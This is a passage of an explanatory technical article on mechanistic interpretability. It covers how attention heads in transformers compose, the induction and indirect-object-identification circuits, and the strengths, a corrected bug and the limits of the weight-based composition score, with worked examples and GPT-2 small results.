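# Measuring how attention components influence one another in transformer models

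## Attention heads, their weight matrices, and the ways one head can affect another

A transformer language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. It keeps one vector for each input token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Attention heads carry information between token positions, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are small feed-forward networks, transform the vector at each position separately. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers still use as a test subject, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

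Heads in later layers receive the outputs of heads in earlier layers, so even a simple-looking behaviour can depend on a chain of heads. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, therefore need to establish which heads influence which. GPT-2 small alone has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, too many to inspect by eye, so researchers have devised a range of metrics to identify the pairs in which one head influences the other. Some metrics need only the model's weights, while others use the activations (the vectors that the model computes on a particular prompt), the results of altering the computation, or statistics over many inputs.

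Most of this work takes its vocabulary from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The paper rewrites the transformer's equations in an equivalent form that is slower to run but makes the connections between heads explicit.

### The residual stream and the computation of one head

The residual stream is the vector at each token position. It begins as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token, to which GPT-2 adds a learned vector for the position. Each layer then applies linear maps to the stream, computes an output from the result, and adds that output to the stream. So the stream at any depth is the sum of the embeddings and the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs. In GPT-2 small, the stream has $d = 768$ dimensions, and each head's internal vectors have $d_{\text{head}} = 64$.

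The column vector $x_i$ is the stream at position $i$. A head has four weight matrices. $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ each have shape 64 × 768, and $W_O$ has shape 768 × 64. A head computes its output as follows.

1. The head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ for the position that is gathering information, and a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ for every position it could gather from.
2. The attention score for the pair is $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. In GPT-2 small the divisor is 8. A mask excludes positions later than $i$, so that the model cannot use tokens it has yet to predict.
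3. The softmax exponentiates the scores for position $i$ and divides each by their total. The resulting weights $A_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one. They form the attention pattern.
4. The head computes a value $v_j = W_V x_j$ at each position and takes the average of the values, weighted by $A_{ij}$.
5. It multiplies this average by $W_O$ and adds the product to the stream at position $i$.

Queries, keys and values can drop out of the formulas altogether:

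$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j,$$

where $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$ and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. The QK matrix determines where a head attends, and the OV matrix determines what it copies from there. Both have shape 768 × 768 but a rank of at most 64, because everything has to pass through a 64-dimensional bottleneck. At least 704 of the 768 dimensions of the stream are thus invisible to any one head's values, and the same holds for its queries and keys.

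A good reason to work with these products instead of the four separate matrices is that different matrices can produce exactly the same head behavior. If $W_Q$ is multiplied by any invertible 64 × 64 matrix and $W_K$ by the transposed inverse of that matrix, both matrices change, but $W_{QK}$ and the head's behavior stay the same. $W_O$ and $W_V$ can also be changed together in this way without changing their product.

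The formulas below use column vectors, as Elhage and colleagues do, and "attention score" always means the number before the softmax. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, instead writes the stream as row vectors, which transposes every matrix, and uses "attention score" for the weights after the softmax. L9H6 means layer 9, head 6, both counted from zero.

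### Q-, K- and V-composition

Suppose head 1 is in an earlier layer than head 2. Let $o_i$ be what head 1 writes to the residual stream at position $i$, and let $r_i$ be everything else in the stream there, so that head 2 receives $x_i = r_i + o_i$. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways $o$ can affect head 2. It can change the queries through head 2's $W_Q$ (Q-composition), the keys through $W_K$ (K-composition), or the values through $W_V$ (V-composition).

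Putting the sum into the formula for the attention score separates the effects on queries and keys:

$$\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\; s_{ij} = r_i^{\top} W_{QK}^{2} r_j + o_i^{\top} W_{QK}^{2} r_j + r_i^{\top} W_{QK}^{2} o_j + o_i^{\top} W_{QK}^{2} o_j .$$

The term $o_i^{\top} W_{QK}^{2} r_j$ is Q-composition, which uses head 1's output at the attending position. The term $r_i^{\top} W_{QK}^{2} o_j$ is K-composition, which uses head 1's output at the position that may receive attention. The last term uses head 1's output at both positions. All of these terms affect the attention pattern only through the softmax, so their effect depends on the competing scores. Adding 1 to a score that is already far above the rest changes almost nothing, but adding 1 when the top scores are close can change where the head attends most.

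V-composition leaves head 2's attention pattern alone and changes what the head moves. Ignoring MLPs and normalisation, the part of head 2's output that came through head 1 is

$$\sum_j A^{2}_{ij}\, W_{OV}^{2} \Big( \sum_k A^{1}_{jk}\, W_{OV}^{1}\, x_k \Big) = \sum_k \big(A^{2}A^{1}\big)_{ik}\; W_{OV}^{2} W_{OV}^{1}\; x_k .$$

This has the same form as a single head's output, with $A^2A^1$ as the attention pattern and $W_{OV}^2 W_{OV}^1$ as the OV matrix. Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. For instance, two heads that each attend to the previous token form a virtual head that copies from two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues often saw previous-token heads but no heads that attend two tokens back, and they suggest that virtual heads may already serve that function.

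Q- and K-composition allow no such reduction, because they change the attention pattern. In a thought experiment from the same paper, an attention-only model is run once to record its attention patterns, then again with those patterns held fixed. The output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens. Information still flows from head to head through the values, but changes to queries and keys have no effect. With the patterns fixed, removing the virtual-head terms from a small two-layer model barely changed the loss. The researchers suspected that virtual heads matter more in larger models, where the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of layers and the number of triples with the cube.

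Two heads have no direct connection if they use different dimensions of the residual stream. Each head writes into at most 64 dimensions, so the 144 heads of GPT-2 small write into up to 9,216 in total, counted head by head, but the stream has only 768. Much overlap is therefore unavoidable, and finding some between two heads is only weak evidence that training produced a connection between them.

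### The induction circuit

The best-understood case of composition involves induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head makes "sat" more likely as the next token because "sat" followed "cat" earlier. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that came after the earlier copy of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). A logit is the model's raw score for a candidate next token.

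Prefix matching is the difficult part because the vector at "sat" initially contains nothing about "cat", so nothing makes a key computed from it match a query from the second "cat". A previous-token head in an earlier layer solves this by attending from each position to the one before it and writing a transformed copy of the information there to the current position. The residual stream at "sat" then also contains some information about "cat", so the induction head's key at "sat" matches the query from the second "cat", and the head's OV matrix copies "sat" towards the output.

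This is K-composition, and in the algebra above it takes a compact form. If the previous-token head puts all its attention on position $j-1$, its output at $j$ is $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} x_{j-1}$, and the K-composition term becomes

$$x_i^{\top}\; W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\; x_{j-1} .$$

The product of the two heads' matrices must give a high score when the tokens at $i$ and $j-1$ are the same. Elhage and colleagues expanded the matrix for this term to act on tokens and found that, for the induction heads in their two-layer model, its eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive, roughly as expected for a matrix that matches tokens with themselves. The composition score, a widely used weight-based metric, measures the size of the same product.

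Induction can also work through queries rather than keys, as in a mechanism that Olsson and colleagues describe in GPT-2. Models whose residual stream contains position embeddings have more possible routes of this kind than models without them.

Olsson and colleagues had causal evidence that induction heads matter in small models, but mostly correlational evidence for large ones. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds an ablation experiment, which removes part of a model's computation. Setting the output of all induction heads to zero reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance at predicting synthetic token sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Zeroing an equal number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect. The weights behind induction heads can be simple,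 at least in small settings. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a minimal task and a modified two-layer architecture, training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the parameters. In the paper's experiments, 3 of those dimensions accounted for the emergence of the induction head.

### Indirect object identification

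The induction circuit exhibits one kind of composition, while another standard example, the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), contains all three. In IOI, the model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the task in *Interpretability in the Wild* and described a circuit of 26 heads that GPT-2 small uses to perform it. They traced the connections by path patching, which replaces what one head sends to another while leaving other routes unchanged.

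At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". Induction heads at the same position attend to "went", the token after the first "John", because previous-token heads have marked it as following "John". In ordinary induction, this would promote "went" as the next word. In the IOI circuit, the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads instead record that the name has occurred before, and where. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend from the final "to" back to the second "John" and copy this record to the final position. There it changes the queries of the name mover heads so that they attend less to "John". The name movers attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

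| Sending heads | Receiving heads | What changes in the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads (L2H2, L4H11) | Induction heads (L5H5, L6H9) | Keys, at "went" |
| Duplicate-token heads (L0H1, L3H0) and induction heads | S-inhibition heads (L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10) | Values, at the second "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | Name mover heads (L9H6, L9H9, L10H0) | Queries, at the final "to" |

Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one on 99.3% of 100,000 such prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the task to study the model's mistakes, reports an accuracy of 79.7%. Both figures could be right, because the first compares only the two names. The correct name's average probability was 49%, so another word could sometimes have ranked first.

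The task does not require this chain. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on a symbolic version with six names and a fixed template. A model with one layer and two heads solved it perfectly, even though heads in the same layer cannot compose. A model with a single head chose between the two names at chance. A metric that recovers the connections in the table therefore recovers a property of GPT-2 small, which learned from ordinary text, rather than a requirement of the task.

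### What complicates the algebra

The formulas so far omit layer normalisation, which the model applies to the residual stream vector before each layer: it subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, then multiplies by learned weights and adds a learned bias. Every step except the division can be folded into the neighbouring weight matrices. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so an earlier head can affect a later one merely by making the vector longer, which shrinks every other contribution. At one position and one layer, the division rescales all contributions equally, so their ratios stay the same. The factor differs between layers, and Elhage and colleagues caution that this makes virtual heads from different layers hard to compare. Many analyses leave normalisation out of the equations, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge doing.

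Position is a bigger problem for the QK matrix. Most current models have replaced GPT-2's position vectors with rotary embeddings, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, introduced. These add nothing to the residual stream. The head instead rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, one pair of coordinates at a time. With $R_m$ for the rotation at position $m$, the score becomes

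$$s_{ij} = \frac{(R_i W_Q x_i)^{\top} (R_j W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} = \frac{x_i^{\top}\, W_Q^{\top} R_{j-i} W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}},$$

because undoing one rotation and applying the other leaves a rotation by the difference, a property that *Conformer-based End-to-end Speech Recognition With Rotary Position Embedding* (2021) writes out for the two-dimensional case. In place of one QK matrix there is now a separate one for every distance between tokens. The pairs of coordinates also rotate at different rates, and *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that they respond quite unevenly to distance. Two heads may therefore look strongly connected through queries or keys at one distance and weakly at another. Anyone who computes a weight-based metric on such a model has to pick a distance, average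 over several, or ignore the rotation. V-composition escapes the problem, since the rotation does not touch values.

In grouped-query attention, heads share some of their four weight matrices. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) divides the query heads into groups, each with a single shared set of keys and values, to reduce memory traffic when a model generates text. With eight groups, a large T5 model almost matched the original's average quality (47.1 against 47.2) in under a fifth of the time per sample. Because the heads in a group share keys, an earlier head that changes a key changes it for the whole group. K-composition values for these heads also share the factor $W_K$, so they are not independent findings.

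MLPs are the hardest component to account for because an MLP computes $W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}} x)$, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, and no fixed matrix can replace it on all inputs. If head 1's output reaches head 2 through an MLP, the product of the two heads' matrices omits that route. This omission is significant, since MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. In the IOI task, Wang and colleagues could remove any single MLP after the first layer without much harm, but GPT-2 small failed when they removed all of those later MLPs together.

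### What "interaction" can mean

A claim that one head affects another may mean that it can do so, that it does so on a given input, or that the effect matters for the output. The weights help determine whether a direct effect is possible. If head 1 writes only into directions that head 2's matrices map to zero, head 1 cannot directly affect head 2 on any prompt. Otherwise, a direct effect is possible but may not occur on some prompts.

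The weights connecting two heads are the same for every prompt, but whether one head affects the other on a given prompt depends on the activations. In a text without repetitions, the previous-token head still writes information about each preceding token, but none of it matches the induction head's query. Elhage and colleagues observed that induction heads then attend to the first token of the text and do nothing.

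An earlier head can also affect a later one without changing the model's prediction. When a head has no matching token, it tends to attend to a default token whose value vector is small, so shifting its attention from one such token to another changes the attention pattern but moves almost no information. To test whether the prediction depends on a connection, one has to change what passes along it and rerun the rest of the model.

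## The composition score between two heads

An earlier head directly affects a later one through a product of two weight matrices, such as $W_{QK}^{\text{ind}} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ in the induction circuit. GPT-2 small has 28,512 of these products (9,504 pairs of heads, with separate products for queries, keys and values), and each product has 589,824 entries. The composition score, which Elhage and colleagues introduced, reduces each product to one number between 0 and 1. It depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every prompt.

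### The formula

For head 1 in an earlier layer and head 2 in a later one, the three scores are

$$C_Q = \frac{\|(W_{QK}^{2})^{\top} W_{OV}^{1}\|_F}{\|W_{QK}^{2}\|_F\,\|W_{OV}^{1}\|_F}, \qquad C_K = \frac{\|W_{QK}^{2} W_{OV}^{1}\|_F}{\|W_{QK}^{2}\|_F\,\|W_{OV}^{1}\|_F}, \qquad C_V = \frac{\|W_{OV}^{2} W_{OV}^{1}\|_F}{\|W_{OV}^{2}\|_F\,\|W_{OV}^{1}\|_F}.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator measures the size of the product, and the denominator adjusts for the size of each factor, so doubling all the entries of either matrix leaves the score unchanged. The transpose in $C_Q$ puts the query side of head 2's QK matrix next to head 1's output, whereas in $C_K$ the key side is next to it.

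If $x$ is a random unit vector in $d$ dimensions, the mean squared length of $Wx$ is $\|W\|_F^2/d$. Applying this to both factors and to their product shows that $\sqrt{d}\,C$ is the ratio of how much head 2's matrix amplifies head 1's outputs to how much it amplifies random vectors. In GPT-2 small, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 27.7, so a score of 0.072 means that head 2's matrix amplifies head 1's outputs about twice as much as it does random vectors.

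This average treats every input to head 1 as equally likely, which is unrealistic. Elhage and colleagues found that the token embeddings of wider models mostly occupy a fairly small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions. The average gives full weight to a direction that head 1 responds to strongly, even if no text ever produces it.

### Why strong directions dominate

The singular value decomposition shows what makes the score high. It splits a matrix into pieces that each take in one direction, multiply by a strength (the singular value) and put out the result along another direction. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. Let $W_{OV}^{1}$ have strengths $a_i$ and output directions $u_i$, and let head 2's matrix have strengths $b_j$ and input directions $q_j$. Then

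$$C^2 = \sum_{i,j} \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_k a_k^2}\;\frac{b_j^2}{\sum_k b_k^2}\;(q_j \cdot u_i)^2 .$$

The fractions are weights that sum to one, and $q_j \cdot u_i$ is the cosine of the angle between the output direction $u_i$ and the input direction $q_j$. So the squared score is a weighted average of squared cosines over all 64 × 64 pairs of these directions. A pair has a large weight only if head 1 writes strongly along $u_i$ and head 2 reads strongly along $q_j$.

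To see the effect of the weighting, suppose head A writes along a direction $e_1$ with strength 3 and along a perpendicular direction $e_2$ with strength 1. Head B reads $e_1$ with strength 3 and $e_3$, perpendicular to both, with strength 1. The heads share only $e_1$, so the product has norm 3 × 3 = 9. Each head's matrix has norm $\sqrt{9+1}$, so the denominator is 10 and the score is 0.9. If B instead reads $e_2$ with strength 3, the heads still share exactly one dimension, but A writes weakly along it. The product then has norm 1 × 3 = 3, and the score drops to 0.3.

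Adding shared dimensions can barely change the score. If B reads $e_1$ with strength 3 and $e_2$ with strength 1, the heads share both of A's dimensions, and the score is $\sqrt{81+1}/10$, or about 0.906. The second shared dimension adds about 0.006.

A weighted average of squared cosines can reach 1 only if every pair of directions with nonzero weight is parallel. Each head's own directions are perpendicular to one another, so this can happen only when each matrix has a single direction. Two heads that use exactly the same 64 dimensions, all with equal strength, score $1/\sqrt{64}$, or 0.125. Low scores are therefore normal, and even 0.1 can mean a great deal of overlap.

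### The chance level and the random baseline

Two unrelated heads do not score zero. For two directions chosen independently and at random in $d$ dimensions, the mean squared cosine is $1/d$, because the squared cosines with $d$ perpendicular axes add up to one and all axes are alike. The weights in the formula also add up to one, so for randomly oriented matrices

$$\mathbb{E}\,[C^2] = \frac{1}{d},$$

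whatever their singular values. At width 768 this gives a typical score of $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$.

By default, Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shapes, so a score of zero means the overlap expected by chance. Without the subtraction, scores from models of different widths are hard to compare. For example, a raw score of 0.06 is well above chance in GPT-2 small but slightly below it in a model of width 256, where the chance level is 0.0625.

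The subtraction corrects the average but does not account for the spread, which depends heavily on the singular values. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) derives an approximation for random subspaces, which implies that heads with 64 equal singular values would almost always score within 0.001 of 0.036. If one direction dominated each matrix, the score would be close to the cosine of a single random angle, and about one pair in twenty would score more than twice the chance level. Trained heads lie between these extremes, and without knowing their singular values, it is hard to tell how surprising a given excess over the baseline is.

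Elhage and colleagues remark that most heads compose much less than random matrices would. That would fit a model whose heads mostly do not influence one another. However, a software error affected the accompanying diagram, and the published correction does not revisit the remark.

### The two-layer experiment and its correction

Elhage and colleagues tried the score on a two-layer model without MLPs. Their models typically have 12 heads per layer, which gives 144 pairs and 432 scores. This setting suited the metric unusually well because a first-layer output can reach a second-layer head only directly, with no layer or MLP in between. The models also add position information just before computing queries and keys, rather than to the residual stream, so the QK matrix is not distorted by a rotation, as it would be with rotary embeddings.

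In the original diagram, only K-composition stood out, and it involved a single first-layer head. That head attended mainly to the previous token and, to a lesser extent, to the current token and the token two positions back. The second-layer heads it connected to were induction heads. Elhage and colleagues tested them on the first paragraph of a *Harry Potter* novel and on a random token sequence repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics don't help with prediction, and found that the heads attended as the induction account requires.

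A high score alone could not have established that account, because the Frobenius norm discards signs. Multiplying the previous-token head's OV matrix by −1 leaves every score unchanged but makes the induction head attend away from matching tokens instead of to them. An eigenvector of the K-composition term is a combination of tokens that this matrix maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. The eigenvalues are overwhelmingly positive, which indicates that the induction head attends to matching tokens.

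Elhage and colleagues considered whether this check was circular, since they had picked the heads for their large K-composition and were now inspecting the same term. They argue convincingly that it was not. A random matrix has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, and many complex ones, so a product being large does not make its eigenvalues likely to be positive. The same heads' OV matrices, which played no part in the selection, also had strongly positive eigenvalues. This does not prove that each token matches itself, because a matrix whose eigenvectors are not perpendicular can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the score of some tokens for themselves.

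#### The wrong matrix product

After publication, the researchers found that their code had computed a different quantity from the one they had defined. The error came from rearranging the matrix products to keep them small, since multiplying 768 × 768 matrices is wasteful when each has a rank of at most 64. Moving the last factor of a product to the front preserves the trace and the nonzero eigenvalues, but it can change the Frobenius norm. For example, suppose $P$ maps $e_1$ to itself, $Q$ maps $e_2$ to $e_1$, and each maps every other basis vector to zero. Then $PQ$ maps $e_2$ to $e_1$ and has norm 1, while $QP$ is zero.

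For K-composition, the intended numerator and one of the two versions that the code computed were

$$\underbrace{\|W_Q^{2\top} W_K^{2}\, W_O^{1} W_V^{1}\|_F}_{\text{intended}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\|W_K^{2}\, W_O^{1} W_V^{1}\, W_Q^{2\top}\|_F}_{\text{computed}} .$$

The intended product is large when head 2's keys respond strongly to what head 1 writes. The computed product also contains the factor $W_V^{1} W_Q^{2\top}$, which is large only if head 1 reads its values from the directions that head 2 uses for its queries. A previous-token head and an induction head meet both conditions, because the induction head compares the current token with the token that the previous-token head copied. The faulty code was therefore close to an induction-circuit detector, responding very strongly to that circuit and filtering out most other composition.

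The squared norm of the intended product can be computed safely with a shortcut. With $G = W_K^{2} W_O^{1}$, it equals the trace of $W_Q^{2} W_Q^{2\top}\, G\, W_V^{1} W_V^{1\top}\, G^{\top}$, where $W_Q^{2} W_Q^{2\top}$, $G$, $W_V^{1} W_V^{1\top}$ and $G^{\top}$ are all 64 × 64 matrices. The factors can be reordered cyclically here because the expression is a trace.

In the corrected diagram, K-composition with the previous-token head was as important as before, but there was also other composition, mainly between two of the induction heads and a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. With this extra input, an induction head could match a stretch of text longer than one token. Elhage and colleagues had seen more complex induction circuits like this in other models. The bug affected only this diagram, so the eigenvalue results still hold, but the claim that one first-layer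 head accounted for all the significant composition was wrong.

#### More than one previous-token head

Yamagiwa and colleagues repeated the experiment on another two-layer attention-only model, from the TransformerLens library. They looked at the two strongest previous-token heads and the two strongest induction heads. The K-composition score was high for only one of the two pairs linking a previous-token head to the strongest induction head, and many unrelated pairs also had fairly high scores. The researchers count the low score as a miss, partly because their own metric is high for both pairs. Intervening on the model would make that inference safer, since the previous-token head in the low-scoring pair might do little for this induction head.

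Interventions on a different small model do show connections to several heads at once. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer attention-only transformers on short sequences of two labelled images followed by a third image to be labelled. One of the labelled images was always from the same class as the third, so the models had to find the match and copy its label. From the attention patterns, the researchers identified three previous-token heads in the first layer. Each was enough by itself to bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance accuracy. The connections were many-to-many, and the previous-token heads were partly redundant.

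A table of pairwise scores cannot show whether two heads are redundant. If two previous-token heads supply information to an induction head, the table would contain two moderately high scores whether that information is the same or complementary.

### Scores over the course of training

Because the score needs no data, researchers can compute it at every saved checkpoint. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) did so in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* for a two-layer attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters and a width of 256. They divided training into stages using an estimate of how many small changes to the weights leave the loss unaffected, which is calculated without the composition score.

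| Training steps | Main change in the model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Learns which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | Learns common short sequences and starts to use position; the future circuit's heads begin to compose |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads form |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, and predictions improve later in the text |

K-composition between the heads of the future induction circuit began to rise in the second stage, thousands of steps before the induction heads showed their characteristic attention pattern. In later stages, the induction heads' scores with other first-layer heads fell. Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the circuit starts to form before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns.

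"Any measurable change" seems too strong. The same paper reports a small rise in previous-token attention among some first-layer heads during that second stage. The model was by then learning three- and four-token sequences, for which previous-token heads may be useful. The connection may therefore have grown because it helped with short sequences, and induction may have come to use it later. The high final scores of the first-layer heads in the circuit are unsurprising, because Hoogland and colleagues used composition scores to decide which heads belonged to it. The timing is more informative, but it comes from the curves of a single model. Finding the same order in other training runs, or delaying induction by suppressing the early composition, would make the case much stronger.

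### Results in GPT-2 small

The score has performed much less well outside small attention-only models. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) tested it in GPT-2 small on known connections from the IOI circuit, such as those from the duplicate-token head L3H0 to the S-inhibition head L7H9 and from L7H9 to the name mover L9H9. They found that heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than randomly chosen ones. When they plotted L7H9's scores with the other heads, the members of the IOI circuit were hard to pick out.

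Merullo and colleagues also cite Singh and colleagues for the view that the score becomes extremely noisy in larger models. But Singh and colleagues ran their main experiments on two-layer transformers, so the citation adds little evidence about larger models. The direct evidence is the result on GPT-2 small.

Yamagiwa and colleagues tested the same model more systematically. They labelled 36 of its 144 heads with a functional class, mostly following the IOI study. They then ranked all pairs of heads by composition score and measured how strongly labelled heads were concentrated at the top of the ranking, using the area under the precision-recall curve. This area is 1 for a perfect ranking and would be roughly 0.25, the share of heads with a label, for a random one.

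| Type of composition | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|
| Query | 0.227 |
| Key | 0.352 |
| Value | 0.215 |

By this measure, the score was no better than a random ranking for queries and values, and only moderately better for keys. Among the 20 highest-scoring pairs of each type, 16 of the heads had an IOI label and 30 did not, though some pairs of previous-token and induction heads appeared near the top. Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that the test is imperfect, because heads without an IOI label may have real connections that serve other purposes. Still, the result agrees with that of Merullo and colleagues, who used the IOI circuit in a different way.

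One likely reason for the failure is that averaging over all pairs of directions dilutes a strong match between two of them. If two heads in GPT-2 small have 64 equally strong directions each, share one of them perfectly and are otherwise unrelated, the shared direction contributes only one of 4,096 terms to the average and raises the score from 0.036 to about 0.039. This increase would be noticeable among random heads, whose scores hardly vary, but trained heads differ in many other ways that change the score more. Merullo and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's query and value signals occupy only one or two dimensions, and that scoring individual singular directions made these connections visible.

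Dilution would also explain why keys came out best. To match any token with an earlier copy of itself, an induction head needs enough dimensions to distinguish thousands of tokens, so the connection should fill much of the product. A signal to avoid the first name needs only one dimension. This conjecture fits the three numbers, but nobody appears to have tested it by comparing the score with the number of dimensions that known connections use.

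The score is also harder to interpret in deeper models. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that it is often high for heads many layers apart, such as for value composition between layers 1 and 11 of GPT-2 small. The nine layers between them can change the signal, which cannot happen in a two-layer model. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some MLP neurons and attention heads erase information from the residual stream by reading it and writing its negative. The composition score does not account for such erasure because it is computed from a matrix product of only the two heads' weights.

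### Dependence on scaling and preprocessing

Yamagiwa and colleagues argue that the metric has a more basic defect, because it depends on how strongly the weights scale each direction, and some of that scaling is arbitrary. In a model without layer normalisation, the embeddings and every head could write ten times as strongly along $e_2$, and everything that reads $e_2$ could do so ten times more weakly, without changing the model's predictions. In the worked example with a score of 0.9, head B does not read $e_2$, so this rescaling leaves its matrix the same. Head A's strengths become 3 and 10, and the score falls to $9/(\sqrt{109}\,\sqrt{10})$, about 0.27, even though the connection between the heads has not changed.

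The objection is weaker for models with layer normalisation, because stretching one direction would change the divisor in the normalisation and hence the model's behaviour. Rotating the residual stream's coordinates never changes the score. But normalisation makes the score ambiguous in another way, because a researcher can keep its learned weights separate or fold them into the next head's matrices. The model computes the same function either way, but the head's singular values and directions differ. Yamagiwa and colleagues report that preprocessing of this kind substantially changed GPT-2 small's composition scores.

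There is a good argument for folding the weights in, because head 2 in effect applies the folded matrix to the normalised stream. Either way, two sets of published scores for the same model are comparable only if both were computed with the same preprocessing.

The denominator also removes information about the size of a head's output. If head 1's OV matrix were a thousand times smaller, its outputs would be negligible next to the rest of the residual stream, yet all its composition scores would stay the same. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that the norms of the QK and OV matrices vary from layer to layer in GPT-2 small and that scores for value composition tend to fall as the denominator grows. A high score therefore shows that head 2 is well aligned with head 1's output, but not that the output is large enough to have an effect. The unnormalised product would retain the size, but a few heads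 with large weights would then dominate the results.

For query composition, Yamagiwa and colleagues also tried the same formula on only half of the matrices, $W_Q^{2}$ and $W_O^{1}$, leaving out head 2's keys and head 1's values. On GPT-2 small, this simplified score detected labelled heads slightly better than the full score, with an average of 0.303 over the three types against 0.265. However, the simplified score can change when $W_Q$ and $W_K$ change together in a way that leaves $W_{QK}$, and hence the full score, the same.

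### Attempts to repair the score

Instead of adjusting the formula, one can start from what a measure of composition ought to satisfy. Researchers have proposed these requirements for a sending matrix $A$ and a receiving matrix $B$:

- The score is 1 exactly when $B$ maps no nonzero output of $A$ to zero.
- The score is 0 exactly when $B$ maps every output of $A$ to zero.
- Between these extremes, the score rises smoothly with the overlap.

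The composition score meets the second requirement but not the first, as the ceiling of 0.125 for 64 equally strong dimensions shows. A formula that meets the first two counts dimensions:

$$C_{\dim}(A,B) = 1 - \frac{\dim(\operatorname{im} A \cap \ker B)}{\dim(\operatorname{im} A)},$$

where $\operatorname{im} A$ is the set of all outputs of $A$, and $\ker B$ is the set of vectors that $B$ maps to zero. In the worked example it gives 0.5 whether the shared direction is strong or weak.

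This count is useless on a real model. A head in GPT-2 small writes into 64 dimensions, and a later head maps 704 dimensions to zero. In a space of 768 dimensions, two such subspaces almost never share a nonzero vector unless something forces them to. Nearly every pair of heads would therefore score exactly 1, including pairs whose overlap is no greater than chance. An arbitrarily small change in the weights can also move the count from 0 to 1. The first requirement causes this because it counts a barely detectable response as full composition.

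A more practical repair keeps the numerator and tightens the denominator. With both sets of singular values in descending order, a standard inequality states that

$$\|BA\|_F^2 \;\le\; \sum_i a_i^2\, b_i^2 .$$

Dividing by the square root of this sum gives a score that can reach 1 for matrices of any rank. The score is 1 when $A$'s strongest output direction matches $B$'s strongest input direction, their second strongest directions match, and so on. The table below applies all three formulas to head A from the worked example, which writes $e_1$ with strength 3 and $e_2$ with strength 1.

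| What head B reads (strength) | Shared dimensions | Composition score | Dimension count | Tighter denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ (3), $e_3$ (1) | 1 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| $e_2$ (3), $e_3$ (1) | 1 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| $e_1$ (3), $e_2$ (1) | 2 | 0.91 | 1 | 1 |
| $e_1$ (1), $e_2$ (3) | 2 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.47 |

The tighter denominator corrects the score's maximum, but the score still favours strong directions. Two heads that share one strong dimension score far higher than two that share two dimensions with mismatched strengths. If strong directions account for most of what a head does, a metric should favour them. However, evidence from GPT-2 small suggests that some important signals do not travel along a head's strongest directions, and favouring those directions hides such connections.

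The new denominator also complicates the baseline. For randomly oriented matrices, the mean squared score becomes

$$\frac{\sum_i a_i^2\,\sum_i b_i^2}{d\,\sum_i a_i^2 b_i^2},$$

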